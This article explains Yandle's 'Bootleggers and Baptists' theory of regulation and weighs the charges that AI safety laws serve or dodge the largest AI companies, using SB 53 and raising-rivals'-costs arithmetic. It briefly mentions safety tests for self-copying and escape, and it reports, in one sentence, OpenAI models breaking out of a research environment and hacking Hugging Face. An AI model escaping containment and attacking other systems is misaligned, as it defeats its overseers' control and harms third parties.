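# Bootleggers and Baptists Coalitions in AI Safety Regulation

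## Yandle's account of why regulations pass

"Bootleggers and Baptists" is a theory about where regulation comes from that the American economist Bruce Yandle published in 1983. It holds that a rule tends to pass, and to last, when some groups support it on moral grounds and others support it because they will make money from it. The name refers to the laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays, especially in the American South. Economists have since applied the theory to tobacco, trade agreements, health insurance and climate policy. Since 2023, critics have used it to argue that AI safety laws, which are meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, serve the largest AI companies.

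"Baptist" and "bootlegger" have become technical terms. A Baptist supports a rule for a stated moral or public-spirited reason, which need not be religious. A bootlegger is a supporter who profits from the rule. The term does not imply bad faith. Yandle and his grandson, the economist Adam Smith, apply it to legal businesses in their 2014 book on the theory, as Mitch Kokai pointed out in a review for Carolina Journal. When both kinds of supporter back the same rule, they form a mixed coalition, whether or not they have spoken to each other.

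### The Sunday closing laws

The Sunday laws banned selling alcohol on Sundays but not drinking it. Baptists and other religious opponents of alcohol campaigned openly for these laws. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, benefited because the laws shut down all their legal competitors for the day. As Yandle, Rotondi and colleagues (2008) explain in *Bootleggers, Baptists & Televangelists*, a bootlegger could buy from a licensed shop on Saturday and resell at a higher price on Sunday.

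Politicians follow the majority, so a Sunday closing law needs no special explanation where most voters oppose alcohol. Yandle and colleagues explain why such laws also passed where opponents of alcohol were a minority by pointing to a tacit alliance between Baptists and bootleggers. No politician could publicly argue for higher bootlegger profits, but the Baptists supplied an argument any politician could make, about the Sabbath and sobriety. The bootleggers supplied campaign money and other quiet help. The enforcers had no complaint either. Yandle observed in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that the law was easy to administer, because any bar open on Sunday was breaking it.

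The historical evidence for the story is thin. Yandle gave it only a few sentences in 1983. His former colleague Richard McKenzie, in a tribute printed in Boudreaux and Meiners's *The Legacy of Bruce Yandle* (2020), traces it to talk Yandle heard as a young man in Georgia about bootleggers who backed the churches' campaigns. Even for national Prohibition, the historian Daniel Okrent concedes that it is hard to show that gangsters and speakeasy owners financed "dry" politicians, as quoted in the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Blue Laws and Other Cases of Bootlegger Baptist Influence in Beer Regulation*. The story therefore explains why bootleggers would have wanted to fund such politicians, without documenting that any did.

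### The argument of 1983

Yandle developed the theory after his expectations proved wrong. As an academic, he had collected rules that cost far more than necessary. Petrochemical plants, for instance, had to cut emissions by the same percentage at every smokestack, when a single target for the whole plant would have controlled pollution equally well for much less money. He had assumed that regulators did not understand economics and that somebody ought to teach them.

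In 1976 Yandle joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a federal body where he reviewed regulations that other agencies proposed. He was surprised to find that many of the regulators knew quite a bit of economics. He was more surprised that company representatives did not always oppose the expensive rules and were occasionally afraid that he would succeed in getting rid of some.

He made sense of this by dropping his assumption that regulators were trying to minimise the cost of regulation to society and kept blundering. He now assumed that they were minimising their own costs, as most people do. One of these is the cost of making a mistake, and a simple rule that applies to everyone leaves fewer decisions to get wrong. Another is the cost of enforcement, which uniform rules reduce because inspectors can check compliance more easily. Uniformity also looks fair. Finally, there is a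 political cost, because legislators resent an agency that ignores the industries and workers in their districts. This explains why the agency would choose the smokestack rule, which saved it trouble even though it wasted the plants' money.

The second change concerned what industry and labour want from a regulator. Yandle thought they want protection from competitors, new technology and losses that threaten profits and jobs. A carefully written rule can provide that protection while the public sees only the rule's public purpose. An agency that prefers blunt, uniform rules therefore often finds companies that accept or even benefit from them. Yandle thought such bargains succeeded best when the remedy for a large public worry also moved money from one group to another, as Sunday closing moved it from bartenders to bootleggers.

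### A footnote to Stigler and Peltzman

Economists already had several theories of regulation. The public-interest theory is that governments regulate to correct market failures, such as pollution, in which private trade leaves society worse off than it could be. A more cynical theory, regulatory capture, gained ground on it. In this theory, a regulator or legislature comes to serve the industry it regulates at the public's expense. But many groups would like to capture an agency, and economists couldn't use the theory to predict which would succeed.

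George Stigler addressed that gap in 1971 by treating regulation as something that groups buy from government with votes and money. He argued that small groups with much at stake usually outbid large groups whose members each have little at stake. A trade barrier may be worth millions to each of a few producers but cost each consumer only a few cents, so no consumer gains by studying it. Economists call the producers' side of this rent-seeking, which means spending resources to gain income through government favour rather than through better products.

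Sam Peltzman added in 1976 that no group gets everything it wants. His regulator sets a price *p* and seeks political support *S*, which falls as the price rises and grows with the industry's profit π. A small increase in price therefore changes support by

*dS/dp = ∂S/∂p + (∂S/∂π) · (dπ/dp)*

Profit is at its maximum at the monopoly price, so *dπ/dp* is zero and only the first term, which is negative, remains. A small price cut from there barely reduces the industry's profit and pleases its customers, so a regulator who wants support will set the price below the monopoly level. Even a regulator with no public spirit therefore serves some part of the public interest.

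Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), claimed only to add a "footnote" to Stigler and Peltzman. Their theories explain who has the strength to win a favour but do little to explain why lobbyists and politicians spend so much effort on moral argument. His point was that neither moral appeals nor campaign contributions are enough on their own. Smith and Yandle later tied this to Stigler's inattentive voters. As the John Locke Foundation summarised their argument in 2015, people do not study the details of a policy but still want assurance that the government is doing the right thing, which a Baptist provides.

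Arkansas offers a nearly literal test of Yandle's account. Its counties can vote to ban alcohol sales, and liquor stores just outside a dry county lose customers if that county starts allowing sales. Campaign committees must disclose their donors. Jeremy Horpedahl used those filings for an academic article, *Bootleggers, Baptists and ballots*, and described the cases in the Cato Institute's *Not So Unlikely Coalitions* (2021).

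When residents of Sharp County petitioned for legal alcohol sales in 2008, a committee funded mainly by churches raised about $18,000 to oppose them. A second committee, funded by liquor stores in nearby counties and distributors across the Missouri border, raised about $56,000. The two committees spent 94.5% of their combined money on legal fees. Both sued over the validity of the petition's signatures, the courts merged the suits, and the state supreme court threw out enough signatures to keep the question off the ballot. A member of the church group insisted that it had always ruled out taking alcohol money. When the petitioners tried again in 2012, the liquor stores did not take part. The churches raised about $11,000 and spent most of it on advertising, and the county legalized alcohol sales.

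The same thing happened across the state. Petitions failed in seven counties in 2014 and 2016, and in almost all of them an identifiable group of liquor sellers had opposed the petition. Eleven counties legalised sales from 2006 onward, and in ten of them the liquor sellers had organised no committee or had raised little money. The exception was Saline County, where they raised $157,500 and lost to a campaign with more than $700,000, most of it from Walmart.

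These results support one half of Yandle's footnote better than the other. Churches without money behind them usually lost. Whether the liquor stores could have won without the churches is harder to judge, because the usual tactic was a lawsuit over signatures, which depends more on lawyers than on moral standing. The stores also chose where to fight, and may have spent where they expected to win. The churches did provide the public face. In Faulkner County, the local newspaper interviewed the president of a Baptist college for the dry side, and the coverage did not mention the $280,000 that liquor stores had spent.

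Some bootleggers have also succeeded more or less alone, so "it takes both" is better read as a strong tendency than as a law. Yandle and colleagues concede that President George W. Bush openly announced protection for the steel industry in 2002 as help for the industry and its workers. Smith and Yandle also regard the partners as unequal. They describe a moral appeal with no hidden financial beneficiary as "like a sailboat without a breeze", a line quoted in the Cato Institute's *Does Freedom Need Bootleggers*.

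### Details and enforcement

In 1999 Yandle added two observations about what each side wants and does. First, bootleggers care about the details of a rule, while Baptists may care more about its principle. A ban on drinking on Sundays might have suited the Baptists, but it would have ruined the bootleggers' best day, because they wanted less competition without any drop in demand for alcohol. Yandle used this observation to draw up a short list of clues to look for in the text of a statute.

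The Center for Growth and Opportunity describes a recent example from Indiana. The state banned Sunday alcohol sales until 2018 and let only liquor stores sell cold beer. The liquor stores liked both rules. Opening on Sunday would have meant another day of wages for few extra sales, since customers stocked up on Saturday. Grocery stores, which were already open on Sundays, wanted both rules changed. When reform began to look unavoidable, the liquor stores joined the grocers in supporting Sunday sales and kept their monopoly on cold beer, which was worth more to them than the Sunday ban.

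Yandle also observes that Baptists monitor enforcement, which helps bootleggers without any effort on their part. A bootlegger can hardly complain to the sheriff that a licensed bar is open on Sunday, but a church can and will. But the same churches also want the police to pursue bootleggers. For Yandle and colleagues, this is why the alliance stays tacit and narrow. The partners agree on one restriction and disagree on almost any broader one.

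### Contact, money and brokers

The two groups need not conspire, and Art Carden stresses in his Independent Institute review of the 2014 book that Smith and Yandle do not assume they work together. Smith and Yandle distinguish four forms of interaction between the groups.

In the covert form, there may be no Baptists, only a bootlegger who makes their kind of argument. Sloboda (2017), in a review of *Bootleggers and Baptists*, gives the example of an industry that asks for import restrictions, saying they will protect consumers from shoddy foreign goods. Carolina Journal and the John Locke Foundation describe the noncooperative form as the two groups pursuing the same rule separately, as with Sunday closing. Sloboda instead describes it as a split within one group that leads a faction to side with the other. For example, companies with a new technology might join campaigners against companies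 that still use the old one.

In the cooperative form, the bootleggers support the Baptists directly. During the debate over the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health insurance law, Walmart gave a large donation to the Center for American Progress, a pro-reform policy organisation, and signed a joint letter with it and a trade union. Carden notes that the law might have raised the costs of Walmart's competitors. The coordinated form needs a political leader to assemble the coalition. Sloboda's example is President Clinton, who brought the housing industry and home-ownership activists together to press for changes in lending standards.

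Real episodes do not fit these categories neatly. Sloboda classifies the Affordable Care Act as cooperation, while Carolina Journal classifies it as coordination because President Obama kept reshaping the bill to win over health companies that he was criticising in public. The distinctions still matter when weighing an accusation. A donation or a joint letter is evidence of cooperation, but its absence does not rule out a mixed coalition, since the original bootleggers and Baptists left no such evidence.

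Simmons and colleagues (2011) ask, in *Bootleggers, Baptists, and political entrepreneurs*, how natural enemies come to cooperate. They think the Baptist and the bootlegger probably each deal separately with a political entrepreneur, rather than directly with each other. A political entrepreneur is someone alert to political opportunities that others have missed. An elected politician in this role earns contributions, votes and credit, but officials, lobbyists and consultants can play it too.

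Yandle and colleagues had already described a less flattering version, the "televangelist". Baptists and bootleggers distrust each other, so they miss bargains that a broker who can deal with both sides could arrange. The televangelist uses the Baptists' language but also openly seeks a reward. Their example is the group of private lawyers and state attorneys general who settled with the large cigarette companies in 1998. Morriss (2008), in *Bootleggers, Baptists, and Televangelists*, argues that such brokers could strike a deal because they were willing to give up the substance of what the Baptists wanted. On this account, a broker makes the coalition more effective but leaves the Baptists less able to achieve their own goals.

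The economist Jason Shogren modeled bootleggers' payments to Baptists in *The optimal subsidization of Baptists by bootleggers* (1990). In the model, the bootleggers seek rents, the Baptists lobby for what they take to be the public interest, and the bootleggers can pay for some of the Baptists' lobbying. The subsidy that serves the bootleggers best is greater than zero, except under a particular set of conditions. It buys what Shogren calls a "moral smoke screen", which makes it very difficult for outsiders to distinguish rent-seeking from public-interest activity. Existing estimates of rent-seeking may therefore be too low.

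That result is awkward for both the accuser and the accused. A company that gives money to a sympathetic campaign is doing what the model predicts a bootlegger would do. But because rent-seeking is hard to see in the model, the model fits a case where nobody finds any about as well as a case where somebody does. An investigator can use it as a reason to look for payments, but not as a substitute for finding them.

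### What the theory predicts and what it leaves open

A rule with both kinds of supporter should be more likely to pass than a rule with only one. Such rules should also tend to be uniform, simple to administer and hard on newcomers. These coalitions sometimes lose. In late nineteenth-century London, the Salvation Army took customers from the pubs and worshippers from the Methodists, and both tried to use the local authorities against it. According to Carden's summary of the book, they failed after the *Times* supported free speech.

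The theory also predicts that a rule produced by a hard-won political bargain will survive an economist's demonstration that it is wasteful, because repeal would take something valuable from the people who benefit from it. Yandle expected reform mostly after an outside shock. New technology can make the protection worthless, as when microwave and satellite transmission overtook the wired network of the telephone monopoly AT&T and opened more lucrative markets that regulation barred it from entering. Migration, a jump in energy prices, or new information about what a rule costs the public can also lead to reform, as can a change in the agency or the congressional committee that oversees it.

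Yandle's premises do not settle whether a regulation is good. In 1983 he assumed that an existing regulation is worth at least what its supporters spent to get it, but he declined to assume that it is worth the total cost to winners, losers and regulators. Smith and Yandle are more pessimistic, arguing that the groups may spend nearly all their gains on the struggle to obtain them, which is a loss to society whoever wins. That loss comes from the contest over the regulation and should be weighed against whatever harm the regulation prevents.

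The Sunday laws show that who supports a regulation and whether it works are separate questions. Policymakers have defended these laws as a way to reduce drinking and the crimes that come with it. According to the Center for Growth and Opportunity, Michael Lovenheim and Daniel Steefel found that the rate of fatal road accidents changed little in states that repealed their Sunday bans. They needed accident records to find this out and could not have learned it from even a complete list of the laws' supporters.

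## What is alleged against AI safety rules

The theory reached the AI debate in 2023, after Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, asked Congress to regulate his own industry. Testifying before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May, he proposed a new federal agency that would license any AI work above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away. Models would have to pass safety tests before release, for example on whether they could copy themselves and escape onto the internet, and independent experts would audit the results. Senator Dick Durbin could not recall large companies ever coming to "plead with us to regulate them", according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023).

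Altman also told Senator Jon Ossoff that the scheme should not hold back smaller companies, open-source models or researchers working at a small scale. He said the law could set the threshold by the computing power that goes into a model, but he preferred one based on dangerous abilities, such as helping someone create a new biological agent. He told another senator that he owned no shares in OpenAI. These remarks answer only part of the later accusation. A threshold that exempts today's start-ups would still apply to any that grew big enough to challenge OpenAI, and a company can profit from a rule even if its chief executive owns no shares.

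Big technology companies did not all want licensing, and some people outside the industry did. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of current AI, wanted a cabinet-level body and something like the American system for approving drugs, in which a developer must show that a product's benefits outweigh its harms. According to the law firm Pillsbury, several senators from both parties also favoured a licensing agency.

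### The charge of regulatory capture

Three weeks later the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's terms to this debate in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). His Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of approved AI companies, protected from start-ups and open-source competitors. He thinks the bootleggers usually win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail", but in his account the big banks co-opted the law and are now much larger.

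Andreessen uses "bootlegger" more harshly than Yandle does, calling bootleggers "cynical operators". He also says that people paid by universities, think tanks or campaign groups to warn about AI are probably bootleggers. In Yandle's sense, they are bootleggers only if they would profit from the rule itself. They may have a financial interest in public worry about AI, but a licensing law that shut out start-ups would not obviously raise their salaries.

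Andreessen has interests of his own. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, backs start-ups, and he has announced investments in AI companies such as Cognition and TypeSafe AI. Confino (2023) pointed out in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'* that he also sat on the board of Meta. Meta releases AI models that it calls open-source. A licensing regime that burdened start-ups and open models could cost him money. When Confino asked which "big companies" he was accusing, a spokesperson declined to give examples. Andreessen wrote that identifying the actors and impugning their motives isn't enough, and that the arguments of both groups deserve consideration "on their merits".

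In Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, Yandle wrote that Altman's appeal for regulation "may well be altruistic—who can know?" but that it also revealed a potential bootlegger. A company that helps to write the standards for everyone else may gain from having moved first. Yandle saw other potential bootleggers at Microsoft, whose president compared an AI licence to a driving licence, and at Google, whose chief executive called AI "too important not to regulate". With the Sunday laws, one group made the moral argument and another profited, but a single AI executive might sincerely make the argument and also profit.

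Yandle worried most about the form AI regulation was taking. Older agencies studied a problem, held hearings and issued rules that lasted. He expected AI regulation to become a continuous negotiation among the large developers, officials and campaigners, partly in "sandboxes", where companies try out new products alongside regulators. In these sandboxes, companies could learn what their competitors were building. He feared that they would start to behave like a cartel and that radically new products would never appear. He gave no example of a product that such a process had stopped.

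In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI "czar", made the best-known accusation against a single company. He wrote that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) reports that Sacks was responding to an essay in which Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark described being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, extended the criticism to an "AI safety industrial complex". *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he accused safety groups of using their influence in California to make law for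 the whole country.

Anthropic had backed a California law, SB 53, that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols. Its chief executive replied to the accusation within a week. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) said that the law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because they are among Anthropic's most important customers. The exemption is the better argument, because a start-up that trains its own model instead of building on Claude is a competitor. KQED reported that Amodei had also told an interviewer that Anthropic did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused" of it, so the accusation may have influenced what the company asked for.

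The two men resumed the argument in August 2026. Sacks, who had left his White House job, warned that any AI regulator would be a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue American driving licences. He predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval while China carried on without such delays. Amodei said Anthropic tried to design proposals that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, accepted part of Sacks's economic argument but rejected his conclusion. He compared AI regulation to food-safety rules, which restaurant chains probably find easier to follow than family restaurants do. San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and Kahn thinks diners are better off with the rules.

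The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, accepts that many safety advocates are sincere and says it would be unfair to claim that they are trying to capture regulators. It argues that advocates teach lawmakers to see a new technology mainly as a source of danger, and that lawmakers who know little about it then rely on the large developers for expertise. In its view, those companies can then define the legal categories so that the costs fall on others. Established companies have already paid for lobbying operations, while founders who have not yet started their companies have no lobbyists. R Street concludes that the result is the same as if the industry had lobbied directly for favourable laws.

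R Street also explains why AI companies might want protection. It reports that five or six companies have taken turns at the technical lead, with another ten close behind, and that quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80% since 2023. Companies under that much pressure have a good reason to want a rule that burdens their rivals. This is evidence only of a motive, and R Street says only that capture "may be a rational strategy". It also mentions a second motive, heading off harsher regulation by helping to write a milder rule. A company with that motive would be trying to weaken regulation, as other critics accuse the industry of doing.

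Some people who distrust the companies still want AI regulated. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called President Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Joe Lonsdale, an investor in Anthropic, has warned that the rules the two companies promote could leave a few companies in control of the market, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026). His stake gives him a reason to welcome that outcome, so his criticism is harder to explain as self-interest than Andreessen's.

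### The charge of avoiding regulation

Critics on the other side think the companies use safety to escape binding rules. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, borrow a distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who studied how file-sharing programs got around copyright law. A company can reduce the burden of law by avoiding an existing law or by changing a future one. Companies usually change future laws by lobbying, and Yew and Judge argue that they can also do so through technical safety work.

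Yew and Judge's main example is evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. Several companies have promised to add safeguards if these tests show that a model has reached a certain level of danger. Companies describe evaluations as rigorous, which makes these voluntary promises look sufficient, but they also describe the science of evaluation as very young, which makes binding law look premature. OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that evaluation practices were "nascent" and that officials should help to develop them. In 2024, when California was considering SB 1047, an earlier and more demanding bill than SB 53, Anthropic cited the same immaturity as a reason not to legislate in too much detail too soon. Research grants and government testing institutes make evaluations more credible, which Yew and Judge think strengthens the case for leaving companies to govern themselves.

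Companies have also sought exemptions for open-source AI. Google told the European Union in 2021 that the planned AI Act should not cover open-source software because it was critical to innovation. The final law exempts free and open-source systems, except for high-risk and certain other uses. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, asked for open-source exceptions in SB 1047. Yew and Judge add that "open-source" has no settled meaning in AI, so a company can describe its models in whatever way brings lighter rules.

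Their last example is alignment, the work of making an AI system behave as people intend. Some companies now use AI systems to supervise the training of others. Yew and Judge worry that talk of taking humans out of this process hides the workers it still depends on and makes it harder to say who is liable when something goes wrong. They argue that officials who judge a technique solely by its stated purpose may miss its effect on regulation, but they do not claim that any of these techniques fails to protect people.

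*How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) accuses AI executives of talking about possible future catastrophes to draw attention away from harms that are already happening, such as discrimination and deepfakes. Kayser-Bril wrote it for AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the social effects of automated systems. He compares the AI industry with the tobacco companies, whose executives decided in December 1953 to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research, but he considers the AI executives' tactic new.

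Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly a sequence of events. European Commission documents from 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In March 2023, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. In May, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a letter about the risk of extinction. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the letter's wording and praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

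This order of events fits his theory, but also a simpler one. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and officials may have started to worry about more powerful AI because they had seen AI improve. Kayser-Bril also disagrees with Yew and Judge about the AI companies' tactics. He thinks the companies have dropped the tobacco industry's call for more research, while Yew and Judge find that OpenAI and Anthropic ask for more research before binding rules.

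Critics on the two sides sometimes interpret the same fact in opposite ways. Altman saw exempting open-source developers as a safeguard against favouring large companies, while Yew and Judge see the same kind of exemption as a possible loophole for large companies. Some critics fault Anthropic for supporting state laws, and others fault it for resisting them. Both could be partly right, because Anthropic backed SB 53 and objected to details of SB 1047, so an accusation needs to specify the bill and preferably the clause.

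### Four claims that need separate evidence

Both accusations combine four factual claims, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that a company would gain from the outcome its critics say it wants, whether that is a strict rule, an exemption or no binding rule. The second is that the company worked for that outcome. The third is that its efforts changed whether a law passed or what the law says. The fourth is that the public is worse off than it would be under a realistic alternative.

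| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The company would gain | The rule costs its rivals more than it costs the company, or a voluntary standard spares it the cost of a binding one | The rule exempts its rivals, or costs the company more than it could earn from weaker competition |
| The company worked for the outcome | Filings, letters, testimony or payments that concern this bill | The company opposed the outcome or took no part |
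| Its work changed the result | A clause passes from the company's submission into the bill, or a legislator changes position after its campaign | The clause was already in the bill, or the bill already had enough votes |
| The public is worse off | Higher prices, fewer competitors or more accidents than the alternative would have brought | The rule prevents harm that is worth more than it costs |

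Nearly all of these critics base the first claim on incentives. R Street describes those incentives most fully, while Yandle says only that a sheltered market "could" favour OpenAI. R Street, Yandle and Andreessen do not estimate what a particular rule would cost a company and its rivals. Yew and Judge also reason mainly from business incentives. Amodei's reply about the revenue exemption challenges the first claim for SB 53, at least with respect to small competitors.

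The second claim has better support. Altman asked for licensing, Anthropic backed SB 53, and Yew and Judge quote written submissions from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. But recommending a licensing agency at a hearing is very different from working for a particular bill, which lobbying records can help to check. Kayser-Bril has less evidence. Signing a letter about extinction is not a request to weaken the AI Act, so he has to infer that purpose.

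Sacks made the third claim most directly when he called Anthropic "principally responsible" for the wave of state regulation, but his post offered no evidence. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) cites a count of about 1,000 AI bills introduced by American legislators in the first four months of 2025. To show that one company was responsible for most of the state bills, Sacks would need evidence from many legislatures. Amodei's statement suggests a narrower influence. He says that Anthropic proposed an early version of the exemption in SB 53, which would mean that it changed the law's text, but in a way that helps smaller companies. Google requested an open-source exemption and the final AI Act contains one, but the request alone does not show that legislators acted because of it.

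The fourth claim depends on how dangerous AI is. Andreessen argues that AI has no goals, that people control it, and that the idea of it deciding to kill humanity is a "category error". If he is right, a rule against that danger would have costs and no benefit, whoever supported it. His claim that people control AI looks weaker now than in 2023. In July 2026, as Kahn reported, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. R Street says that safety laws create opportunities for capture however large or small the risks are. That may be true, but the public could still gain from a captured rule if the risks are large enough. Yew and Judge leave the fourth claim open, because they do not say that the safety techniques fail.

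The alternative with which regulation is compared matters as much as the size of the danger. R Street compares regulation with private governance, Kahn with having no safety rules, and Kayser-Bril with a stronger AI Act. Dickinson, a law professor sceptical of new technology laws, warns against the "Nirvana fallacy", the economist Harold Demsetz's term for comparing an imperfect situation with an unattainable ideal. Dickinson directs the warning at people who expect too much of legislation, but it applies equally to anyone who compares a flawed law with a perfectly competitive market.

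Dickinson's own example is the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018. A wealthy property developer had funded a ballot initiative on privacy, and legislators feared that voters would approve it. They hurriedly passed their own law to head it off, relying partly on language and guidance from lobbyists and industry insiders, who softened its requirements. The law probably protected privacy less than the initiative would have. The state attorney general's office expected small companies to bear a disproportionate share of the compliance costs. Dickinson presents this as a case of capture, but he also says that the law meaningfully expanded users' rights and that no one need have acted in bad faith.

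## Working out who would profit from a rule

A company usually has to pay to comply with a rule, so it profits only if the rule also weakens its competitors or benefits it in some other way. Economists call weakening competitors through regulation "raising rivals' costs."

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared this tactic with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss until its competitors give up. The predator loses money now and can only hope to earn it back later. A company that raises its rivals' costs can benefit sooner, even if the rivals stay in business, because they soon produce less and it can then charge more or sell more. A compulsory product standard may also exclude rivals while being "virtually costless" to the company that wanted it.

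A rule that applies equally to every company can still raise costs more for some than for others. Salop and Scheffman cite the economist Oliver Williamson's analysis of an industry-wide wage agreement. Every employer paid the higher wage, but it raised costs more for the small companies, which relied on labour, than for the large ones, which relied on machines.

Their model has one dominant company and many small rivals. When the rivals' costs rise, they supply less, and the dominant company can sell its usual quantity at a higher price. It profits if that price increase is larger than the increase in its own average cost. For a small change, the price increase is

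*Δp = ΔMC / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ) · εₛ))*

Here *ΔMC* is the increase in rivals' cost of supplying one more unit, *σ* is the dominant company's market share, and *ε* and *εₛ* measure how strongly demand and the rivals' supply respond to price. If the dominant company has half the market and both responses equal 1, the price rises by a third of the increase in the rivals' costs. With 90% of the market, it rises by only an eleventh. A company that already dominates therefore has less to gain from burdening its few small remaining rivals.

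Established companies can also profit from a rule that limits what the whole industry sells. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in 1975 that polluters prefer direct controls to pollution taxes for this reason. A tax takes money from companies for every unit they emit, while a limit on emissions reduces output, so prices rise much as they would under a cartel and the companies keep the extra money. The limit can also keep newcomers out. Yohe, commenting on their article, restated their point that regulated companies have the means to lobby for the controls they prefer. Yohe added that economists usually prefer taxes, but that they and the companies should sometimes both prefer quotas. A company's preference for a control is therefore not evidence that the control is bad.

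The licensing agency that Altman proposed in 2023 could limit supply like a quota if it granted few licences, which would raise licence holders' profits. A law that only makes developers publish documents does not restrict how much AI they sell, so it would not raise profits in this way.

### Fixed costs and the sponsor's break-even

Many compliance costs are fixed. A developer needs roughly the same team to write a safety plan whether it has a thousand customers or a million. Suppose a rule costs every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion and 10% for one that takes in $200 million. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 11% in the third quarter of 2026. At that margin, the smaller company would earn $22 million a year before the rule and $2 million after it.

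A rule that imposes a fixed cost would hurt the smaller company without necessarily helping the larger one. *Raising rivals' fixed costs*, by Hviid and Olczak, points out that the traditional theory of raising rivals' costs concerned variable costs, which grow with each sale. A fixed cost does not make each additional customer more expensive to serve, so a rival that stays in business has no immediate reason to raise its prices or sell less. The larger company gains if the rival closes, invests less in its next model or never enters the market.

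A rough test of whether the rule's sponsor would gain is

*(revenue rivals lose) × (share the sponsor captures) × (sponsor's margin on those sales) > (sponsor's own cost)*

If the sponsor captures 30% of its rivals' lost revenue and earns a 40% margin on it, each dollar they lose brings it 12 cents in profit. To recover $20 million, it needs them to lose about $167 million. That is more than four-fifths of the revenue of a single rival with $200 million in sales, or about 8% of the combined revenue of ten such rivals.

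The answer depends heavily on the inputs, all of them invented here except the 11% margin:

| Case | Sponsor's added cost | Share captured | Margin | Revenue rivals must lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $20 million | 30% | 40% | $167 million |
| Customers spread among many companies | $20 million | 10% | 40% | $500 million |
| Low margin | $20 million | 30% | 11% | $606 million |
| Sponsor already does most of what the rule requires | $2 million | 30% | 40% | $17 million |

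The estimate should use the profit margin on additional sales, which may be well above the company's overall margin. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) found that AI models cost a great deal to train and very little to run for one more user. The added cost should exclude anything the sponsor would have spent without the rule.

The test also assumes that prices stay the same. A company with $10 billion in revenue could recover the $20 million by charging 0.2% more, if it lost no customers. An accuser could be right even if few customers switched supplier, because weaker competition might keep prices slightly higher than they would otherwise be. With AI prices falling as fast as R Street describes, an effect of that size would be very hard to detect.

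Vipra and Korinek's work also makes it harder to judge who profits from a law by what happens after it passes. They expect the market for the most capable models to tend towards monopoly because training is expensive and talent, data and computing power are scarce. If only a few companies remain in five years, that might have happened even without a safety law. They also recommend quality and safety standards, because customers of a near-monopoly cannot easily switch to a competitor.

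### The small-company exemption in SB 53

The result changes if the rule exempts small companies, as California's does. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained such a model, or started to, and had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Its affiliates' revenue counts, so a small laboratory under a large company's control cannot use the exemption.

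Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has lighter duties. It must publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers.

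In the invented example, the company with $200 million in revenue no longer has to pay the $20 million cost. It loses no sales because of the rule, so the sponsor gains nothing from that company. The sponsor still pays its own $20 million and may lose customers to exempt rivals if it passes the cost on. Any gain has to come from other large developers. A developer with $600 million in revenue would pay 3.3% of its revenue, compared with 0.2% for the sponsor, but it would have to lose 28% of its sales before the sponsor broke even.

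A rule built this way would therefore be hardest on medium-sized developers, not start-ups. It could also discourage a company from growing past $500 million, because the full duties would then apply all at once.

The computing threshold excludes even more companies. *SB 53 FAQs*, written when a draft of the bill set the revenue line at $100 million, reported that experts put the cost of a training run at the threshold in the high tens of millions of dollars. At that time, only OpenAI and xAI had publicly known models above it. The threshold is a fixed number of operations, so more companies will cross it as computing gets cheaper, although the revenue line will still protect the smaller ones. The California Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definitions, so the legislature could later narrow or widen the exemption.

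### Estimates of what compliance costs

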